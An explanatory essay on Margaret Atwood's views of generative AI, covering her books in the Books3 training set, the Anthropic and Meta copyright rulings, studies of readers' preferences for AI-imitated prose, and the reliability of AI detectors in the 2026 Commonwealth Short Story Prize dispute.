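# Margaret Atwood on AI, creativity and authorship

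## Her books as training data, and what writers are owed

Margaret Atwood, born in 1939, is a Canadian novelist, poet and critic who has published since 1961 and has won the Booker Prize twice. Her best-known novel, *The Handmaid's Tale* (1985), imagines a religious dictatorship in New England that forces women to bear children for its elite. Her trilogy from *Oryx and Crake* (2003) to *MaddAddam* (2013) follows the survivors of a biological catastrophe in a world of commercial genetic engineering. Books like these have given her a reputation as a forecaster, and since 2023 interviewers have asked her about generative AI, software that learns patterns from large collections of existing work and produces text, images or sound on request. She also has a stake in the subject because those collections include some of her work.

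Text chatbots run on large language models. To train one, a developer gathers an enormous quantity of text and splits it into words and parts of words. The model predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right piece more likely. There may be billions of these numbers, and after enough repetitions they encode grammar, many facts and habits of style. The developer then adjusts the model further so that it answers users. The finished model does not store a novel as a file, though models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training data. But someone has to copy the novel to train on it, and most of the legal dispute concerns that copy.

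### Thirty-three books

On 19 August 2023 *The Atlantic* published *Revealed*, an investigation by the journalist and programmer Alex Reisner (2023). Reisner described obtaining a dataset that Meta had used to train its model LLaMA and extracting the part labelled Books3. Each book was a single line many thousands of words long, with no title or author attached. He wrote a program to find the ISBNs, looked them up, and identified more than 170,000 books among roughly 190,000 entries. Thirty-three were by Atwood, compared with nine by Haruki Murakami and 102 by L. Ron Hubbard. The overall count includes reissues under separate ISBNs, so 33 may overstate the number of different works.

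Shawn Presser, an independent developer, made Books3 from a copy of the pirate library Bibliotik. He told Reisner that without such a collection, only OpenAI and other rich companies could build these systems. Meta, Bloomberg and the research group EleutherAI had all trained models on it. Nobody outside OpenAI could say which books it had used for ChatGPT. So when Atwood writes about "the bot" that has taken in her work, she is treating several products as one, and Reisner could not link the most famous of them, ChatGPT, to Books3.

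Her reply, "Murdered by My Replica?", appeared in the same magazine a week later. Language Log's *Stepford authors* reprints a passage in which she makes three complaints: companies used her books without asking, they used pirated copies when they could have paid "the measly price of 33 books", and the resulting product could take her place. She treats all three with humor, writing that the companies expect to make a lot of money from her words, "so they could at least buy me a coffee".

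Atwood bases her fear of replacement on a comparison with *The Stepford Wives*, the 1975 horror film in which the husbands of a Connecticut town have their wives copied as robots. The robots keep the wives' identities but lose the contrariness that irritated the husbands, and then they kill the originals. Atwood casts the AI companies as the husbands and herself, "in my capacity as an author", as a wife. In her scenario, someone will request a Margaret Atwood novel, the machine will "glurp forth 50,000 words", and nobody will need her to write them anymore. The one improvement she grants the machine is that it won't make typos. The comparison is about a customer who prefers the compliant version, so it works as a complaint even if the copy is poor.

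It is unclear how literally Atwood meant the murder. A few weeks later, in October 2023, Atwood (2023) made fun of writers' complaints about AI, including her own, in *Margaret Atwood On a “Margaret Atwood” Story by AI*. She reported that writers were handwringing about machines that trained on pirated books and "don't chew their food". Her complaints about permission and payment are easier to take seriously than the murder, because she had put her name to them elsewhere without joking.

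### Permission

In July 2023, a month before Reisner's article, Atwood signed an open letter from the Authors Guild, the largest American organisation of professional writers, to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI and IBM. According to The Guardian (2023), the signatories asked the companies to get permission to use their books, to pay for past and continuing use, and to pay when AI output uses their work, "whether or not the outputs are infringing". The last demand goes well beyond existing copyright law, which gives an author no claim over a new text merely because its maker learned from her work.

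The companies invoke fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. As Reisner summarises the defence, they claim that the models produce new works instead of replicating the old ones, and that these new works do not hurt the market for the originals. Jason Schultz, who directs a technology law clinic at New York University, told Reisner the argument was strong. It draws on a more intuitive idea, that training is a kind of reading, and nobody needs a licence to learn from a book they have read. A few writers agree. When Harley Rustad asked Canadian authors for *The Walrus* how it felt to find their books in Books3, most were angry, but the poet Christian Bök said he was honoured and that machines, like children, "do not need our permission to become literate".

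A federal judge in San Francisco largely accepted the analogy in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by three authors against the maker of the chatbot Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on their books was fair use so long as Anthropic had acquired the copies lawfully. He likened the authors' worry about competing texts to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. The ruling was a clear but narrow defeat for Atwood's demand for consent. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide for claimants, notes that the finding on training applies only to the three named plaintiffs.

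The poet George Murray gave Rustad probably the best short reply to the analogy between AI training and reading. Murray also resents universities photocopying his poems for students without paying, but he said a student may come to like the work and buy the next book, and "an AI will not". Reading supports the market for books, but training may not, and evidence could settle whether training damages that market.

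### The price of 33 books

The authors did much better on piracy. Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate sites and sent the matter to trial. In the same ruling, he found that Anthropic had acted lawfully when it later bought print books in bulk, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. By that reasoning, the measly price of 33 books, which Atwood had joked about, was close to all a company had to pay. Atwood would earn nothing from any copies bought second-hand, since those sales pay the author no royalty.

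Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 per book, and Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small. Claimants came forward for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works. The first payments, of $2,203.56 per title (about 70 percent of the award), were due in the week of 23 November 2026 for titles whose claimants agreed on the split. The rest should follow once Anthropic makes its last deposit, which the settlement requires within 30 days of the company's stock market debut in mid-November.

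Atwood's 33 books do not automatically qualify for the settlement. It covers books that Anthropic downloaded from two other pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2021 and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in 2022, so being in Books3 does not qualify a book. Each title must also be on the settlement's works list and have an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent. Someone must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Publishers are often responsible for registration, and some authors have lost their award because their publisher never registered the book.

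The following comparison is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of what Atwood will receive. Its assumptions are that all 33 titles qualify, that a new paperback costs $18 and earns its author an 8 percent royalty, and that author and publisher split the award equally, the default for trade books.

| | Total for 33 titles | Author's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One new copy of each at $18 | $594 | about $48 |
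| Settlement, first payment ($2,203.56 each) | $72,717 | $36,359 |
| Settlement, full award (about $3,000 each) | $99,000 | $49,500 |

The author's part of the settlement is roughly a thousand times the royalty because the two sides negotiated with statutory damages in mind rather than the price of a paperback. US law lets a court order damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The payment per work also depended on how many people claimed. The Authors Guild calculated that it would have been around $4,876 if claims had stopped at the 264,809 works counted when the lawyers filed for approval.

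Lawyers' fees, awards to the named plaintiffs and expenses come off before anyone is paid. According to Katy Hershberger's *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (2026), the $2,203.56 is what remains after those deductions, but the publisher's half still has to come out of it unless the author holds all the rights to the book. That half has caused a good deal of bitterness. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a calculation that Bloomsbury, the British publisher of *MaddAddam*, stood to collect $21 million for 14,087 titles, along with reactions from authors who thought the money should have been theirs.

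None of this money comes from the companies that Reisner named in 2023. Although Reisner (2025) later reported in *The Unbelievable Scale of AI’s Pirated-Books Problem* that Meta had pirated millions of books for training, far more than Books3 contained, Meta won its own case.

### Replacement, and writers' incomes

That case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, gave the fear behind the Stepford joke its most serious legal hearing. The plaintiffs were thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled two days after Alsup, in the same federal district, and disagreed with much of his reasoning. Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one, since teaching children to write does not give one person the means to produce endless competing books. A company that trains on novels might flood the market with so many machine-made ones that the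 human originals stop selling. Chhabria considered this harm, known as market dilution, a strong reason to deny fair use. Meta won because the plaintiffs barely argued market dilution and offered no real evidence of it. Meta's use of pirated sources did not change the result, though piracy had been decisive for Alsup.

Market dilution differs from the danger Atwood described, in which a machine imitates one particular author and puts her out of business. Chhabria doubted that a writer as famous as Agatha Christie would lose many sales to AI books, but worried that the next Christie might never get noticed. By that reasoning Atwood, with her name and backlist, is among the novelists least exposed to the danger she wrote about. Stephen King likewise wrote in a companion essay in *The Atlantic*, which Michael Schaub reported on for *Kirkus Reviews*, that he did not feel encroached upon yet,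 "probably because I've reached a fairly advanced age".

Atwood made her own prediction about work later. "Will jobs be lost? You bet," wrote Atwood (2026) in *Claude, you are a cutie-pie!*, a newsletter post of 14 March 2026 that is mostly a comic account of an evening's chat with Anthropic's model. She does not say whose jobs, how many or how soon, but she adds that Claude intends no harm and that the losses will "just … happen". She briefly stops joking there, so the prediction seems sincere, but it is too vague to test.

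In November 2025, the University of Cambridge published a survey by Clementine Collett of 258 published novelists in the UK and 74 people who work in the fiction trade. Of the novelists, 39 percent said generative AI had already reduced their income, partly through the loss of other work that supports their novel-writing. Looking ahead, 85 percent expected AI to reduce their income, and 51 percent thought it likely that AI would eventually replace their work entirely. The 39 percent figure is the most informative because it concerns losses that had already happened, but it relies on each novelist's own judgement of why their income fell, and writers worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

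Writers' incomes were also low before ChatGPT. The British novelist Joanne Harris, in *On why we write stories, and while we should reject gen-AI*, writes that the average professional author earns less than £7,000 a year. Harris names no survey, but the figure is close to the £7,000 median that the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects royalties for British writers, reported in 2022 for people who spend at least half their working time writing. The median had been above £12,000 in 2006, and AI cannot have caused the fall because the society's researchers gathered the data before ChatGPT existed. But with incomes this low, a modest loss of copywriting or teaching work could be enough to stop someone from finishing a novel.

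A payment of $1,500, the author's usual half of one settlement award, is useful on such an income, but it is a single payment for past piracy and gives no share of what companies earn from the models in future. A company that buys its copies may owe nothing further if courts follow Alsup. Even a licence fee would not answer every objection. David Bezmozgis, another of the novelists Rustad asked, said "the theft just makes it gross" and thought that people who oppose the technology would oppose it just as much if the companies had paid.

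## Whether a machine can write a novel

A machine can take a novelist's readers only if they like what it writes, and Atwood has been rude about machine writing. In her remarks, she doesn't distinguish between copying a writer's style, writing well, and writing something new. A writer can have one of these abilities without another. A skilled forger may have no ideas of his own, and plenty of original novels are badly written. The evidence also differs for each ability, so it helps to sort her remarks by ability before testing them.

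### "So far" and "never"

Atwood was discussing ChatGPT in public by early March 2023, about three months after its release. *The one where Margaret Atwood gave a cracking WIRED interview* (Manley, 2023) lists it among the subjects of her conversation with the journalist Kate Knibbs. Later that year, according to Neatorama's *Margaret Atwood Reviews an AI's Rendition of a "Margaret Atwood" Story*, the Canadian magazine *The Walrus* asked a chatbot for a short story in her style, and Atwood assessed the result.

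In that review, published in October 2023, Atwood made fun of writers' complaints. She first turns the machines into great white sharks that burp out "ersatz fictions claiming to be by us", then into the pod people of *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, emotionless duplicates who replace the inhabitants of a town. She is exaggerating the fear behind her Stepford comparison until it is silly. The pod people pass for the originals, so the fear she is mocking depends on a machine that imitates well.

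A year later, in October 2024, she put it more plainly, telling Reuters in Copenhagen that "So far, AI is a crap poet" and "it's not a very good fiction writer either". The Star's *I'm too old to get too worried by AI* (2024), which carried the interview, mentions that the year before she had reviewed poems and other writing produced by AI in her name. Her verdict therefore seems to rest at least partly on imitations of herself, which she was bound to read more critically than most people would.

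Government Technology's *What does Margaret Atwood think of AI poetry?* also quotes her saying in the interview that AI poems are "worse than people" and that "You will never get an original creator out of AI", because AI is "a data scraper". She said "so far" about the quality of the writing and "never" about its originality, so the magazine went beyond her words when it took her to mean that AI prose would not improve. Someone could hold both views and still expect a machine to write competent novels within a few years.

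Atwood gave only that one short reason for "never". The first part of her argument seems to be that a model learns from published work, so whatever it produces recombines what people have already written. The second part seems to be that nobody with feelings or a purpose is behind the recombination, so the result can look like a story but lack whatever makes a story alive. Only the first part is plainly in the interview. The second is closer to her joke about the pod people, who look right and feel nothing.

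Readers can judge whether a passage sounds like Atwood, and whether it is any good, without knowing where it came from. But they cannot tell from the words alone whether it had an author, because that depends on how it was made. Atwood's invention the LongPen, which lets an author sign books from far away, illustrates the difference. Manley quotes her saying that the nearest existing device was one for remote surgery. A machine makes the mark on the page, but the signature is Atwood's because she is at the other end, even though a forgery by the same machine might look identical.

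### What readers preferred

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested both how closely writing matched an author's style and how good it was. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and asked them to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage by that author, from which they wrote their own version. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. All three models were available when Atwood spoke in Copenhagen, so the study is a fair check on what she said there.

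Readers then compared passages in pairs, one human and one machine-made, without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they picked the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and picked the closer imitation. The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into that author's prose. They kept the test passage out of the training set.

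The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine's passage. Fifty percent would mean no preference.

| | MFA readers, style | MFA readers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions only | 38% | 43% | 54% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 32% | 19% | 53% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 17% | 19% | 45% | 50% |
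| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures look more dramatic than these. On style, MFA readers chose the fine-tuned passage over the human one by 74 to 26, or about 2.9 to 1, but Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.16. They divide the odds of choosing the fine-tuned passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ratio.

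When the models were given only instructions, the MFA readers agreed with Atwood. In one pair of passages, based on a story by Tony Tulathimutte, a man called Kant comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows and gets a mild response. GPT-4o's version compared the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle and spelled out the anticlimax in its last line. All three MFA readers preferred the human version, and two cited the spaghetti simile in their comments. But all three preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human passage, two of them because they found its narrative voice stronger.

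General readers did not share Atwood's low opinion: they thought the machines wrote better overall even without fine-tuning, and they had no clear preference on style. Their taste is an uncertain guide, because they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the MFA readers. Their preferences still matter, because most people who buy novels do not have an MFA. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026, in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

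The fine-tuned model was unusually good at imitating Atwood's style. Readers found its passage closer to hers than the human imitation in 70 of 72 judgements, the second-highest rate among the 30 authors. They preferred its quality in 48 of 72, the seventeenth-highest rate. General readers made 63 of the 72 judgements. All 72 compared a single machine-written passage with three human ones, and another machine-written passage might have done worse. MFA writers imitating Atwood wrote the human passages, and readers were not asked whether the machine wrote better than Atwood herself.

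Even so, the result makes her look more vulnerable than Judge Chhabria suggested when he doubted that AI books would take many sales from very famous writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree with him, arguing that such authors sell a distinctive voice, which fine-tuning copies cheaply. The median cost of training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words was $81, while their MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Somebody would still have to shape the model's raw text into a book. The readers also did not know that they were choosing a machine's writing, so the experiment cannot be used to predict how many would buy a novel labelled as machine-written.

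Her verdict on AI fiction in 2024 was therefore about right as an expert's judgment of what a chatbot produces on request, but already too harsh for a model trained on a single author. The experiment used only prose, so it did not test her ruder verdict on AI poetry.

A novel may be 200 times as long as a 450-word passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that the models of the time could not maintain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without help, though they thought this was "merely a matter of time". Companies have since replaced those models, so that limit and Atwood's "so far" may not hold for their successors. The summaries also gave the machines the characters and plot, and inventing those is a large part of a novelist's work.

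### Originality

The experiment did not test Atwood's "never". Her reason, that AI is a "data scraper", describes how companies collect training data better than how a model writes. In the passage that the fine-tuned model wrote in her style, only 15 words, about 5 percent of the text, matched her books exactly. They appeared in three short phrases, and some may have come from the summary. The researchers had discarded any draft that copied the original passage, so the figure slightly understates how much the model copies, but the passage was clearly not assembled from her sentences. The lack of copying does not show that the passage said anything new.

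Learning from other people's books does not by itself rule out originality, because novelists learn that way too. Atwood told WIRED that she first read *Animal Farm* expecting a story about animals, and Manley notes that George Orwell became a key influence on her. If she made something new out of Orwell, her objection to the machine has to depend on the other step in the argument, that no one is there to make anything new. Readers cannot settle whether that is true by judging a text without knowing who or what wrote it.

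Researchers can find some evidence about novelty in the text itself by comparing many stories. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, whose work Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, found that help from generative AI made individual stories more creative but more similar to one another. This supports a weaker claim than Atwood's. A culture that relies on these tools may get more uniform fiction, even if some individual stories improve.

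### Death of an Author

*Death of an Author*, a book from the spring of 2023, complicates the idea that there is nobody behind machine-made fiction. That January, the publisher Pushkin Industries asked Stephen Marche, a Canadian novelist and essayist, to produce a short novel that was 95 percent computer-generated. Marche (2023) described how he did it in *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop*. The novel was to be about 25,000 words long, and its victim is a famous Canadian writer called Peggy Firmin.

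Firmin has a good deal in common with Atwood, whose friends call her Peggy. In the extract that Marche published in *AI Wrote 95 Percent of This Murder Mystery*, Firmin is 80, has curls like Atwood's, has written more than forty books and has won the Booker Prize. Her best-known novel came out in 1984 and was adapted into ballets and operas, while Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* came out in 1985 and has also been adapted into both. Unlike Atwood, Firmin trained as a fighter pilot, wrote hugely popular detective stories and pioneered the use of AI in literature. Her obituary includes an invented tribute from Atwood, who appears under her own name as a close friend. The resemblance looks deliberate, though Marche does not mention Atwood in his essay on making the book. A few months later, Atwood published an essay in which she asked whether her replica had murdered her.

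Marche worked out the plot himself while skating with his daughter and walking with his son. He then asked ChatGPT for passages and used Sudowrite, a program that rewrites text on request, to make them more active or conversational. For striking images he used a third system, Cohere. He fed it descriptions of the smell of coffee and kept refreshing until it produced an image he liked, "like fog burning off a field". He wanted the prose to sound like Raymond Chandler, but asking for Chandler produced a "tepid, banal rip-off". He got better results by asking for a murder scene in the style of Chinese nature poetry, making it active and conversational, and then converting it to the style of Hemingway.

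Marche found the software very good at imitating kinds of writing but weak at basic storytelling, and he seems to have planned around this. Much of the published extract consists of a funeral invitation, a news report, an obituary and a condolence message, where readers expect flat prose. The hero dismisses the condolence message as boilerplate. The reviews Marche quotes range from "pretty good!" to "halfway readable", similar to Atwood's opinion of AI fiction the following year.

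Marche was unsure whose book it was. At first he wanted only his own name on it, reasoning that nobody credits the camera for a photograph, but he changed his mind because he had not written it. He says that he is legally the author but that "a machine wrote it based on my instructions". His legal claim may be weaker than it sounds, because the US Copyright Office announced in March 2023 that it would register only the human contribution to works containing AI-generated material. The book came out under the pen name Aidan Marchine, which ChatGPT had suggested.

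It seems fairest to call Marche the author. He devised the plot, chose the tools, rejected most of what he disliked and knew which version of a sentence was worth keeping. The machine supplied 95 percent of the words but a much smaller share of the decisions, so *Death of an Author* is poor evidence that a machine can write a novel. It is better evidence against a step in Atwood's argument, because the text recombines existing writing and still has a human author.

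Marche has little patience with worries about originality, which he thinks "died well before the arrival of AI" because of sequels and reboots. His model for AI fiction is hip-hop. In 1973 DJ Kool Herc took a few seconds of other people's funk records and repeated them on two turntables, which was completely derivative and also the start of a new art. The comparison is good, but it supports Atwood as much as Marche, because Kool Herc, rather than his equipment, judged which few seconds were worth repeating.

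## Knowing who wrote a text

Marche told his readers how he made his book, but most readers have only the text and the name on it to tell them who wrote it. Atwood took up this problem on 22 June 2026, in her speech accepting an honorary doctorate from the University of Granada. The speech, printed in full in Universidad de Granada's *Discursos pronunciados en el acto de investidura como doctora honoris causa* (2026), is mostly a defence of the humanities. She thinks North American universities are under pressure to treat the humanities as inessential, just as students have found that AI will do their coursework.

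### The student essay

Her argument starts from the claim that "you cannot think if you cannot speak." She supported it with an aphorism that she said was credited to W. H. Auden: "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?" The line is older than Auden's career. Graham Wallas, an English social scientist, printed a version in 1926 and attributed it to a little girl, and E. M. Forster attributed it to an old lady the following year.

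The first of these claims is too strong. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues pointed to people who lost nearly all their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. The aphorism makes a weaker claim, that people find out what they think by putting it into words, and Atwood's point about essays depends only on that. Writing an essay is supposed to teach the writer, so a student who gives the job to a chatbot has "learned nothing, except how to cheat". She could also see why honest students might join in if everyone else was cheating and benefiting from it.

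Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested something close to this in 2025. They had 54 people write short essays, a third using ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The gap narrowed in later sessions, when people knew the question was coming. The study was small, and remembering a sentence is very different from learning to argue, but the result fits Atwood's complaint.

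But AI can also teach. In 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported an experiment with 194 physics students at Harvard, who learned one topic in a class built around solving problems together and another at home with an AI tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Its designers had instructed it to guide students one step at a time and not to give whole solutions, so the students still did the work. Atwood's claim therefore holds up reasonably well for a student who has a chatbot write the entire essay, which is the only case she described. She did not discuss a student who writes a draft and asks a chatbot to point out its weaknesses.

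Atwood noted that teachers have gone back to tests and short essays written in class. These teachers know who wrote an essay because they watched the student write it, but hardly any other readers see a text being written.

### Orwell's novel-writing machines

Atwood then turned to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the regime plans to secure its power by removing from the language the words people need in order to think. "Will AI be able to accomplish this?" she asked. "Let's find out." Her answer is a dry joke, since finding out would mean living through it, and she makes no prediction.

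Orwell's officials cut words out of the dictionary to limit thought, but a chatbot has a bigger vocabulary than most of its users. If AI narrows what people can say, it will more likely be because many of them accept the same ready-made phrasing. Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI-assisted stories resemble one another is slight evidence of that, though their writers were free to refuse the help.

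The novel also has machines that write fiction, and these fit the present better. They produce what Atwood called "romantic slop for the masses", using the current word for bad AI output. Julia, the heroine, services the machines. She doesn't care for reading and sees books as a commodity "like jam or bootlaces", but she can describe the whole process, from the Planning Committee's first directive to "the final touching-up by the Rewrite Squad". Marche worked in much the same way on *Death of an Author*, but he did both the planning and the final touching-up himself. Atwood said such a machine was fantasy when Orwell was writing in 1948, but perhaps it isn't now. Her evidence was a dispute over a short story prize.

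### The Commonwealth prize

The Commonwealth Foundation, which Commonwealth governments fund, has run a competition for unpublished stories since 2012. In 2026, according to The Free Press (2026), readers and judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. The literary magazine *Granta* published the five on 12 May. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", a story by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir about a farmer who tries to kill his wife. Within a week, readers were saying that AI had written it. They pointed to its many sentences of the form "not X but Y" and to a grove that "hums", a word they associated with chatbots.

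Some of them used AI detectors, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram and Grammarly rated the story 100 percent AI-generated, while GPTZero classified it as entirely human and QuillBot put the likelihood that a machine wrote it at zero (Newswav, 2026, reposting a report from The Independent). *Granta* asked the chatbot Claude, which answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human".

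The foundation refused to use AI detectors. On 19 May its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that giving unpublished work to a detector raised problems of consent, and that until a reliable tool existed the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". The consent objection was already weak for the five winners, because *Granta* had put their stories online. On 22 June, the day of Atwood's speech, Farook (2026) reported in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation had since questioned the winners about how they worked and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It was satisfied that AI had not written the stories.

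Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported. He said he had written six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone and refining each line before moving to the next, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). He explained that chronic illness makes long typing sessions impossible, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). *Granta* has stopped publishing the winners. The foundation has delayed opening the 2027 competition until January to review its procedures, as The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026) reported.

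Atwood said that two AI analysis sites had judged that a machine wrote the text and two had judged the opposite, which matches the press reports. The sites were AIs too, so she wondered what anyone could conclude from them. She suggested that people might go back to "real human writing" or end up in *1984*. She thought the second unlikely, "but let's find out". She did not mention the drafts, but she may not have seen a statement that came out the same day.

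### Two against two

Detectors differ enormously in accuracy, so the four verdicts in her question don't deserve equal weight. They would cancel out, as she implies, if the four detectors were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Pangram scored every article as 0 percent AI, and Originality.ai and Grammarly came close to that. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5 to 76 percent, including 66 percent for an obituary of Joan Didion, and Sidekicker.ai gave every article at least 71 percent. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a larger study by the University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas, found error rates near zero for Pangram, while open-source detection misread up to 78 percent of human text as machine-made.

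The most useful comparison for Nazir's case comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. Epoch also had chatbots imitate particular authors after reading five samples of their work. Pangram missed one of the 99 fiction imitations, and GPTZero missed two.

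That makes the split over Nazir's story stranger than Atwood's tally suggests, because Pangram and GPTZero, two of the best detectors available, gave opposite answers. If he wrote the story, Pangram made a mistake that it never made on the test's 165 passages of human fiction. If a chatbot wrote it, GPTZero failed to flag machine-written fiction, which it nearly always catches. The test may also not apply very well to this story. Every passage in it was wholly human or wholly machine-made, so it gives no error rate for a story that a person wrote and then polished with software. Even with no mistakes in 165 passages, Pangram's true error rate on human fiction could be nearly 2 percent.

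Even error rates that low matter a great deal when a prize has thousands of entries. Suppose a competition runs 8,000 stories through a detector that misclassifies 1 percent of human stories and 1 percent of machine-written ones. The chance that a person wrote a flagged story depends on how many entrants cheated.

| Share of entries written by machine | Machine stories flagged | Human stories flagged | Flagged stories that are human |
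| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% (40 stories) | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| 2% (160 stories) | 158 | 78 | 33% |
| 20% (1,600 stories) | 1,584 | 64 | 4% |

So a detector that is "99 percent accurate" could be wrong about two thirds of the people it flags, and nobody knows which row describes a real competition. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discusses the same gap between a tool's general accuracy and its verdict on one text. Nazir's critics checked his story because they thought it sounded like a chatbot, not as part of a scan of all the entries, so a flag is more likely to be correct than the table implies. But their suspicion helps less than it seems to, because the phrases that made readers suspicious may be the ones that set off the detector. When The Independent ran the story through Pangram, it flagged the three-part list "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa"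 as a common AI pattern, though human novelists have long written lists like that.

The same problem arises between detectors. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of human stories, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag the same story once in 10,000 times. If both respond to the same habits of style, it could happen nearly once in 100. Epoch's results show mistakes clustering this way, at least when detectors miss machine text. Pangram missed 10 percent of all the imitations and GPTZero 11 percent, so if their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same passage about 1 percent of the time. But each missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations, and that shared weakness is enough to roughly double the figure. Results from four detectors are therefore weaker evidence than four independent results would be, whether the detectors agree or split.

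Atwood's other point, that the analysts were AIs themselves, is weaker. Researchers can measure how often a detector is wrong by testing it on texts whose origin they know, even if the detector is an AI. Her joke applies better to *Granta*, which asked a general-purpose chatbot for its opinion but had no measured error rate to judge it by.

### Drafts as evidence

Pangram's record on earlier prizewinners makes it harder to dismiss. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that someone ran every winning Commonwealth story since 2012 through Pangram, which flagged the work of only three writers, apparently all 2026 winners. In October Pangram also flagged "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, which had won the Caine Prize for African Writing. According to *The Atlantic*, which published the accusation, Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners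 as fully human. If Pangram simply mistook Caribbean or African literary prose for AI writing, it should have flagged some of the older stories too. But writers now read a lot of chatbot prose and may pick up its habits, which no winner before 2023 could have done.

The Caine Prize conducted its own month-long investigation. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reported that the investigators examined drafts and timestamps, found that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, also investigated the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, who denied using AI, but they dropped his book from their longlist.

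Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that racism played a part in these accusations. A 2023 Stanford study found that many detectors misclassified writing by non-native English speakers, but it predates Pangram, and most studies of Pangram have not found this problem. Even an accurate detector can produce unfair results if people mainly use it to check writers they already doubt.

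For a single disputed story, drafts are probably better evidence than any detector, because they relate directly to how the writer made that text. They are not proof, since a cheat could retype a chatbot's story slowly or ask the chatbot for rough early versions. Farook's statement describes the winners' drafts without reproducing them, so outsiders have to trust the foundation's reading. Atwood was right that the detectors could not settle who wrote Nazir's story, but an editor can still use a good detector to decide which submissions to ask about.

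### Other people's names

Ordinary impersonation is easier to expose, because the person whose name is on the book can say that she didn't write it. In August 2023 Jane Friedman, an American writer on the publishing business, found several books on sale at Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and believed were AI-generated. Amazon first asked whether she had trademarked her name, and took the books down after her complaint spread online. Friedman didn't need a detector to know the books weren't hers, and the fraud would have been the same if someone had hired a person to write them. Generative AI mostly makes such fraud cheaper. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the cost of 100,000 words in a chosen author's style at $81.

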